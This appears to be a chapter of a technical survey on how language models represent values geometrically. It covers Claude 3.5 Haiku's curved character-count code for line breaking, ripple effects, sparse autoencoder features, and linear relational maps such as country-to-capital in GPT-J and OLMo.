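A running count doesn't repeat the way days of the week do, so a network could store it along a single direction instead of a circle, with higher counts further out. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, stores the number of characters in a line so far along a curve that twists through about six dimensions.

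### How Haiku knows that a line is full

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. Human readers can see the margin, but the model receives only tokens, without their character counts. It has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the width from earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. In one test prompt, the width is 50 characters, the current line has used 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain, so the line has to break before the word.

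Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku assigned high probability to line breaks in the right places. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. Haiku could be storing the count along one direction or along a curve, since a weighted sum can also recover a value from a curve, as it did from the pair (x, x²) in an earlier example.

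They therefore averaged Haiku's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. If the averages lay on a straight line, one dimension would account for all the differences between them. It took six dimensions to account for 95%. In the first three, the averages form a shape like a helix.

To test whether Haiku uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed its main dimensions from an early layer. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, they also subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku ended the line.

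### Turning one curve against another

Haiku stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a second curve, and uses attention to compare it with the character count. An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one weight matrix and each earlier token's vector by another, then takes the dot product of the current token's result with each earlier token's result. The larger the dot product, the more the head copies from that earlier token.

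In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After multiplication by one head's weights, the similarity reaches almost 1 when the count is slightly below the width. The head in effect rotates one curve relative to the other, so it attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

To see why one head can do this for every width, suppose counts and widths lie on a circle, with a count of i at 2i degrees and a width of k at 2k degrees. If the head rotates the count by 10 degrees, the dot product is the cosine of 2(i + 5 − k) degrees, which is highest when five characters remain. The peak is at a count of 45 for a width of 50 and at a count of 75 for a width of 80.

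Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code would not let an attention head compare the count with the line width, because the head could only multiply the two numbers. A count of 45 would score 45 × 50 = 2,250 against a width of 50 and 3,600 against a width of 80, although the wider line has much more room left. However, adding a constant to the code would solve the problem, since the dot product of (45, 1) and (1, −50) is −5, the count minus the width. The comparison therefore doesn't require a curve, and the stronger argument for one is precision.

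Even with the curve, a single head's output is ambiguous. For example, one of Haiku's heads produces similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets, and their outputs sum to an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions.

The final decision about whether to break the line needs much less bending. Late in the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum can compare them. When Gurnee and colleagues tested such a sum on real text, it ranked a place with a line break above one without 91% of the time. They suggest that a gentler curve is enough because the numbers cover a much smaller range.

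The researchers also used their understanding of the mechanism to find a way to fool the model. In records of code changes, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to the marker "@@". Inserting this marker into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length drew those heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect.

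### A hundred values in 1, 2, 6 or 100 dimensions

Suppose a network has to store the values 1 to 100 using vectors of length at most 1. The table compares four ways to do it. On the six-dimensional curve, the vector goes once around one circle, twice around a second and three times around a third as the value rises from 1 to 100.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Cosine similarity of neighbours | Distance between neighbours |
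|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| Three circles combined | 6 | 0.991 | 0.14 |
| One direction per value | 100 | 0 | 1.41 |

The line uses the fewest dimensions, but noise of about 0.01 is enough to confuse neighbouring values. The network could spread the values out by using longer vectors, but to match the spacing of the six-dimensional curve, the longest would have to be about 14 times as long, and it would interfere more with other features.

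Normalisation makes long number lines even less useful. Suppose each character adds 1 to the vector along the count's direction, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to that direction and has length 10. After normalisation, only the vector's direction matters. Going from 1 to 2 characters turns the vector by 5.6 degrees, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by only 0.03 degrees.

Giving each count its own direction separates neighbouring counts best, but Haiku could not use much of that separation because its own count is imprecise. Probes trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of about five characters. With perpendicular directions, 42 is as far from 43 as from 7. On a curve, nearby counts are close together, so a small error in the vector usually produces only a small error in the count.

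Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give another reason to bend a line. Later layers can then use weighted sums to compute more functions of the stored value x, including some nonlinear ones. For example, no weighted sum of x and a constant is positive when x is between 60 and 80 and negative everywhere outside that range. If the network also stores x², which bends the line into a parabola, then 140x − x² − 4,800 meets both conditions.

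Bending the number line takes computation. An attention head outputs weighted sums of the vectors it reads, so it can add only limited curvature. In Haiku's first layer, the outputs of each main counting head lie along a nearly straight ray, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added. Heads in the next layer then refine the curve.

### Why the curve ripples

As a side effect of the six-dimensional curve in the table, the cosine similarity between the vectors for any two values falls to −0.44 when they are 20 steps apart, rises to 0.02 at 35 steps, and falls again to −0.33 at 50. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern "ringing" and also found it in Haiku's vectors for character counts.

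They explain the ripples as a result of fitting an ideal arrangement into too few dimensions. Ideally, each value's vector would resemble those of its close neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, which requires about as many dimensions as there are values. For values arranged in a circle, the best approximation in fewer dimensions keeps the slow waves and drops the fast ones. A few slow waves can't add up to a narrow peak with flat surroundings, so ripples remain on either side.

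The same pattern appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbors on either side and repelled the rest. Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled curves as optimal, but whether they are optimal depends on the similarities or forces chosen. They did not prove that training a language model favors the same arrangement.

Ripples also limit how much a network can gain from extra bending. Suppose it uses two equal circles, and the vector goes around one of them once and the other ten times. Neighbouring values now have a cosine similarity of only 0.90, but so do values ten steps apart. This could be useful for addition, where it matters whether numbers share a last digit, but for line breaks, confusing 40 with 50 is much worse than confusing 40 with 41.

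Karkada and colleagues, whose theory explained the circle of months, derive similar ripples for historical years from how often the years appear together in text. They also prove that, for evenly spaced values in a cycle, as a linear readout of position uses more of the waves, its squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Their theory doesn't directly explain Haiku's curve, because text rarely contains words for the current character count. The need to distinguish the counts seems a more likely cause.

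### When similarity measures distance

Modell and colleagues work out when the similarity between two activation vectors measures how closely related their concepts are. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair, such as the number of days between two dates, and make two assumptions about how a model represents it.

The first assumption is that each value has its own direction and that these directions change continuously with the value. A timeline then becomes a curve that doesn't cross itself, and a cycle becomes a closed loop. The second assumption is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity between their directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. This similarity is written as g(d²), where g is a smooth function.

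Since g(0) = 1, the squared distance between two nearby vectors of length 1 is

2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d²

where g′(0), the slope of g at zero, is negative. Each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding step between values. Adding up the steps shows that distance along the curve is proportional to distance between the values, however the curve bends.

Straight-line distance, however, isn't proportional to the number of steps between two values. On the six-dimensional curve in the table, the ripples put the vectors for two values 35 steps apart closer together (1.40) than those for values 21 steps apart (1.70). Along the curve, the distances are about 4.7 and 2.8, which are proportional to the number of steps.

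Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns passages of text into vectors, and on 20th-century years in GPT-2 small. They estimated distances along each curve by connecting nearby vectors and finding the shortest route through the connections. For dates, these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between them, but the evidence for colours was weaker.

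The years were in almost perfect order along their curve, but recent years were further apart. The researchers then replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years between it and 2019, which they used because GPT-2 came out that year. This raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 4.6 times the gap between 1900 and 1910. A model might plausibly distinguish recent years more finely, but the researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

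Their method also requires a reasonable guess about the right distance, which is hard to make for something like emotions. For the dates and colours, the distances matched only after they discarded all but a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often had clear structure too.

### One curve or ten features

Sparse autoencoders cut curves like this one into overlapping segments, as they did with the years in Llama. Gurnee and colleagues used a related method that learns one dictionary for several layers, and found ten features for Haiku's character count. One responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. The ranges became wider at higher counts. Only two or three of these features were active at a time, but together they reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

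Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, warn that curves could use up much of a dictionary. They trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around a circle, and the larger ones slightly reduced their loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs. If adding latents to a common curve keeps reducing the loss, the autoencoder may use them there instead of on rare features. In an extreme simulation with one such curve, a dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

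The danger arises when the benefit of adding latents to the curve falls off more slowly than the frequency of the remaining features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they varied the points' distance from the centre, as would happen if a feature varied in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping the autoencoders. Gurnee and colleagues also found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into much the same ranges, although some features split further by line width.

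To recover a curve from its segments, researchers have to know which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done to find the weekday circle, works poorly because latents for distant parts of a curve may point in unrelated directions. Grouping latents that tend to activate together worked better. A related method, which also uses information about which latents tend not to activate together, recovered known features such as temperature and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

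The separate features are more useful when researchers don't yet know what a model is tracking. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to study line breaking with probes and interventions alone, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They didn't expect, for instance, that Haiku would store the line width only at the line breaks. They learned what to look for from the dictionary's features, although many of these seemed only vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on specially wrapped text.

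Once Gurnee and colleagues knew the quantities, the curves gave a simpler explanation than separate features did. If ten features for the count each interact with ten for the width, describing the comparison takes 100 interactions, while describing it with curves takes only a rotation. They call the extra detail a "complexity tax". They still used separate features for the parts of the process that involve meaning, such as predicting that the next word is "aluminum", because those parts have no obvious scale along which to draw a curve.

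### Curves in other models

Several studies from 2026 found curved codes elsewhere. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced a probe that searches for the functions of a value that a weighted sum of the activations can predict best. In Llama 2-7B's activations for songs, films and books, the best-predicted function was close to the release year itself, but others roughly separated the decades. For places in the United States, some functions picked out individual states. Adding vectors from the release-date curve had some success in shifting the years Llama gave towards the intended ones, so the model appears to use this curve.

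A model's activations can contain a regular pattern without the model being able to use the information. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of several types of language model. The period-10 wave was stronger in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, than in a transformer, but a measure of how well a linear readout can separate the corresponding groups of numbers was about a hundred times lower in the LSTM. A strong wave shows that the groups have different averages, but individual numbers may vary so much around those averages that the groups overlap. Gurnee and colleagues also drew their curve through averages, so their interventions are important evidence that Haiku uses it.

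T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the character count in open models, using text wrapped at 150 characters, and found smooth curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. Three dimensions explained at least 94% of the variance between the average vectors, so these curves lie in fewer dimensions than Haiku's. The layers where the count was easiest to read also came later than in Haiku. T-Tech didn't test whether the models use the curves. Because every line had the same width, it also couldn't tell whether its probes were detecting the characters used or the characters remaining.

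How well a model predicted line breaks did not depend on its size alone. GPT-2 XL got 20% of them right, while the smaller Pythia-410M got 64%. T-Tech suggests the difference comes from the training data and how much wrapped text it contained, but did not train models on different data to check.

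## Capitals and chief executives: which facts training makes linear

Dates and character counts have a natural order, which a curve in activation space can follow. Facts such as "the capital of France is Paris" have no such order, but language models retrieve many of them almost linearly. For some relations, such as country to capital, a single linear map turns any subject's activation vector into one that gives the right answer. For others, such as company to chief executive, researchers have not found a map that works, although the models recall many of the facts correctly.

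### Estimating the map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested 47 relations on several models, mainly GPT-J. Let s be the activation vector at the subject's last token (such as "France") in an early or middle layer, and let o be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, but Hernandez and colleagues tried to replace them all with

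o ≈ βWs + b

where W is a grid of weights, b is a constant vector and β is a single number. Each relation has its own W and b, which have to work for every subject.

They calculated W from eight examples of a relation instead of training it. For each example, they calculated how much every entry of o changes when an entry of s changes slightly. These slopes form a matrix J. W is the average of J over the eight examples, and b is the average of o − Js. Suppose there were only two examples, and s and o were single numbers. If o is 3 with a slope of 2 at s = 1, the first example gives the line 2s + 1. If o is 5.5 with a slope of 3 at s = 2, the second gives 3s − 0.5. The averaged map is 2.5s + 0.25.

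The factor β corrects for slopes that are too shallow. In four relations that Hernandez and colleagues measured, the output changed between two subjects by 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as W predicted. Setting β to 2.25 for all of GPT-J's relations raised the average share of answers the map got right from 43% to 59%. An exactly linear function has the same slope everywhere and would need no correction, so even the successful maps are approximations.

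Where the map works, the answer can be read linearly from the subject's vector, s. The model's score for "Paris" is the dot product of o with the word's output vector, u. Leaving aside normalisation, this equals u·(βWs + b), a weighted sum of the entries of s plus a constant. Each possible capital therefore has its own readout weights for s. This is more flexible than the word-vector analogies, which add the same offset to every country. Hernandez and colleagues also tried a fixed offset, and it matched the model's answers less often.

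### The spread across relations

They tested only facts that GPT-J got right, and scored the maps on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same answer as the model. Causality is how often the map can be used in reverse to change the model's answer. For example, to make GPT-J say that Miles Davis played the guitar, they took the vector o′ from a sentence about the guitarist Cat Stevens, calculated which change to s should turn o into o′, and made that change while the model was running.

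| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 15% | 25% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

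Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the lowest-scoring relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer. That may contribute, but Pokémon evolutions scored far lower than past tenses, even though they have fewer possible answers.

None of the other linear methods tested exceeded 6% on chief executives. But these methods used at most eight companies as examples, so a better linear map may exist. The existing map is also of some use, since it changed the named executive in nearly a third of the causality tests.

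Both scores count an answer as correct if its first token is right, which can overstate a map's accuracy. In a later test in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026), a model asked where people had studied answered "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could score well without identifying any particular university.

### Counting pairs in the training data

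Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training text. They used GPT-J and the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, all of which have public training data. For OLMo, they could also reconstruct the order in which the models saw the data. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for 10,488 subjects and objects and counted how often each pair, such as France and Paris, appeared in the same training sequence. They then estimated maps for 24 factual relations at eight points during training.

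A relation's average number of subject-object co-occurrences correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality was above 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together more than about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that passed the threshold early in training already had good maps by then, so a long training run was not necessary. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps.

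Accurate recall and linear retrieval usually went together, but not always. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for that relation was 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Causality could also be higher than accuracy. At one point in training, the map from foods to their countries had a causality of 65%, while the model's accuracy was 42%.

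The relationship is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use measurements of how linear a relation is to estimate how often an object's name appears in the training data. For held-out relations, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true frequency about 70% of the time. The model's confidence in its answers and its accuracy were much less informative.

Merullo and colleagues say they cannot show that frequency causes linearity. That would require training models on texts that differ only in how often certain pairs appear, which they considered too expensive. Other differences between relations could therefore explain the result. For instance, there are few countries, and people write about them in many contexts, whereas most companies appear in a narrower range of text.

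Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker relationship in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B. Faithfulness varied about as widely, with 88% for capitals and 5% for chief executives, but its correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.46. That figure isn't directly comparable with the one from Merullo and colleagues, who used causality and a different type of correlation. Still, the frequency of the answer alone correlated more strongly with faithfulness, at 0.57, so how often a pair appears together may not be what matters most.

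### What the subject's vector already contains

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a relation is linear when the subject alone is enough for the model to retrieve the answer. To test this, they estimated a map from the prompt "… is known for", which mentions no relation, and checked how highly it ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

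First names are not "known for" their gender, but the gender map worked better than the ranking predicted, probably because it had only two possible answers. The maps for parents and chief executives, which had hundreds of possible answers, did even worse than predicted.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested the two parts of the formula separately, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. The map for capitals got 12 right. When they kept its constant b but took βWs from the map for largest cities, it still got 12 capitals right, while b alone got none. Here b seems to determine whether the map gives the capital or the largest city, and βWs seems to supply what is specific to the country. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8.

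A country's vector thus seems to carry several likely answers before the model outputs one. Hernandez and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J answered only 2% of these prompts correctly, but applying the relation's map to the subject's vector recovered the true answer in 54%.

### How next-word prediction can produce directions

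The frequency result does not explain why training produces linear structure at all. Elhage and colleagues had argued that linear features suit a network built from weighted sums. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) instead derives linear structure from the training objective.

A language model's softmax function gives each word a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. So in the earlier intervention example, the log-odds of "king" over "queen" are the dot product of the final activation vector, f(x), with the difference between the two words' output vectors.

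Suppose that whenever the text leaves gender open, the odds of the male word over the female one are the same for every such pair, including "prince" and "princess". Then f(x) must have the same dot product with both differences for all these texts. The two differences therefore match in every direction that the texts' activation vectors use, so gender has a single direction there.

Real text rarely meets this condition, because the odds of "king" over "queen" differ from the odds of "actor" over "actress". Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, based on texts that determine the gender of the next word. Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the actual next word. This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores for "king" and "queen" further apart. The direction of the push depends on the texts and is the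 same for every pair of words that differ only in gender.

Suppose male texts have the activation vector (1, 0) and female texts (0, −1). If the difference between a male and a female word is (a, b), the loss for the pair is approximately e⁻ᵃ + e⁻ᵇ. Suppose the difference starts at (2, 0) for one pair and (0, 2) for another, so the two are perpendicular. After training time t, gradient descent in very small steps gives a = ln(e² + t) and b = ln(1 + t) for the first pair, and the same values swapped for the second. At t = 10 the differences are about (2.86, 2.40) and (2.40, 2.86), with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and both continue to turn towards the direction (1, 1).

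Jiang and colleagues prove this kind of convergence only for a simplified part of the training problem, and they assume that concepts are either on or off and that each combination of concepts corresponds to one word. When they trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts, the differences for each concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish sentences was closer to the difference between French and Spanish words than to the differences for most other concepts, but the match was much weaker than in the simulations.

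### Angles that the objective leaves open

The softmax formula fixes dot products between texts and words, but not angles between words. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every word's output vector by ten and divide the first coordinate of every text's vector by ten. The model's predictions stay the same, but two perpendicular word vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the predictions stay the same under any invertible linear change to the word vectors, as long as the text vectors change to compensate, and also if we subtract a constant vector from every word's vector.

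Park, Choe and Veitch used this freedom to define a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. With the ordinary dot product, the weights that measure a concept can differ from the direction that changes it, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". Park and colleagues proved that the two coincide under the causal inner product, which links probing to steering.

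They also reported that independent concepts in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular when measured this way. According to Lee and colleagues, Golechha and Nandi objected that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. In the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest Llama 2 model, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016. A value near zero for gender and language is therefore weak evidence that the measure has captured their independence. The objection doesn't affect the proof, or the evidence that differences such as "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" point in similar directions, which random vectors would not do.

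Linearity does not depend on the choice of angles, because stretching the space keeps parallel lines parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, models with the same output probabilities either all have a given linear property or all lack it.

### Exact solutions, and where ReLU departs from them

Under Jiang and colleagues' theorem, the directions for a concept become perfectly parallel after enough training, but in practice they often end up only partly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculated the whole course of training for a small network with two concepts, shape and colour. They measured the cosine similarity α between two differences: red square minus red circle, and blue square minus blue circle. If α is 1, shape has the same direction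 whatever the colour. When α is lower, a shape probe trained on red objects is less accurate on blue ones.

The interaction between shape and colour reduces α. It is the part of the representation that depends on whether exactly one of "square" and "red" is true, which is the XOR from the Othello section. If ν is the squared length of the interaction part divided by that of the shape part, then

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

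Yang and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, ν ends up at √(νₓνᵧ), where νₓ is the ratio in the inputs and νᵧ is the ratio in the target outputs. If νₓ is 1 and νᵧ is 0.04, the final ν is 0.2 and α is 0.67. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction part, α reaches 1.

The result can also depend on when during training researchers measure α. If the shape part dominates in the data as a whole and the initial weights are small, the network learns shape well before the interaction, so α stays close to 1 for a long time before falling to its final value.

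In the linear network, α always reaches 1 when the targets have no interaction part, whatever the inputs. With the same targets, and under some further simplifying assumptions, α reaches 1 in a very wide ReLU network only if νₓ is at most 1. If the interaction completely dominates the inputs, α goes to −1, so the shape directions for red and blue objects are opposite. A ReLU network therefore depends more on structure already in its inputs, and less on its targets, than a linear network does. With a smooth, S-shaped function instead of ReLU, the results can stay close to the linear theory.

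Yang and colleagues also prove that, in these networks, both kinds of nonlinear function tend to weaken the alignment of the activations they are applied to. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 by removing the nonlinear function from its last MLP layer. Alignment improved for all 18 language pairs, such as English and Spanish, but probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

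### Theorems about the last layer, evidence from the middle

The results of Jiang's and Park's teams rely on the softmax formula, which applies only to the final activation vector, so they can't explain why linear probes tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues report the same mismatch between theory and practice for interventions. In one study of features such as sycophancy and refusal, both probes and interventions worked best at layer 15 of 28. Several of the known nonlinear representations were found in the last layer.

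The relational maps follow the same pattern for the subject. In GPT-J, the map from athletes to their sports worked well when Hernandez and colleagues took the subject representation s from layers 7 to 17, but its faithfulness fell steeply after that. They suspected that later layers discard information about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. To test this, they removed "plays the sport of" from the prompt, so that the sport came directly after the athlete's name. The map then kept improving in the later layers.

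This suggests that part of the mismatch comes from comparing different features. The theorems describe how the last layer represents properties of the next word, while many probes test for properties of the text so far, which the last layer may no longer need. But that doesn't explain why the middle layers store those properties linearly.

Yang and colleagues' theory covers earlier layers, at least in deep linear networks. It predicts that α moves steadily from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer, and they found the predicted rise with depth in image networks. A steady change can't produce a peak in the middle, so the peak in language models needs another explanation.

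### Nonlinear retrieval without a compression advantage

The packing scheme and the onion representation use nonlinear codes to fit more information into a few dimensions. A model may retrieve chief executives nonlinearly without using such a code. A neuron could respond only when the text mentions a particular company and the question is who runs it, and then write the executive's name into the residual stream. The company, the question and the name could each have their own direction. The retrieval would still be nonlinear because the neuron computes an AND, but it would use extra neurons without fitting more information into the same dimensions.

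Training could favour a different solution for capitals because they are useful in many contexts. An article about France may mention Paris whether or not anyone asks for the capital, so adding Paris to the vector for "France" early on is useful. Once the vectors for all countries contain their capitals in a similar form, one map can extract them. If few texts about a company name its chief executive, there is little benefit in adding the name to the company's vector in advance, or in giving all such names a shared form.

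This account is an inference, but it fits both the frequency result and the finding that relations tend to be linear when the subject already brings the answer to mind. Space could still play a small part, since leaving rarely needed names out of a company's vector reduces interference with other features. Researchers could test this account by training a model on many more texts that mention companies with their chief executives. If frequency is the cause, a linear map should appear in a model like OLMo-7B once the average pair has occurred about 1,000 times.
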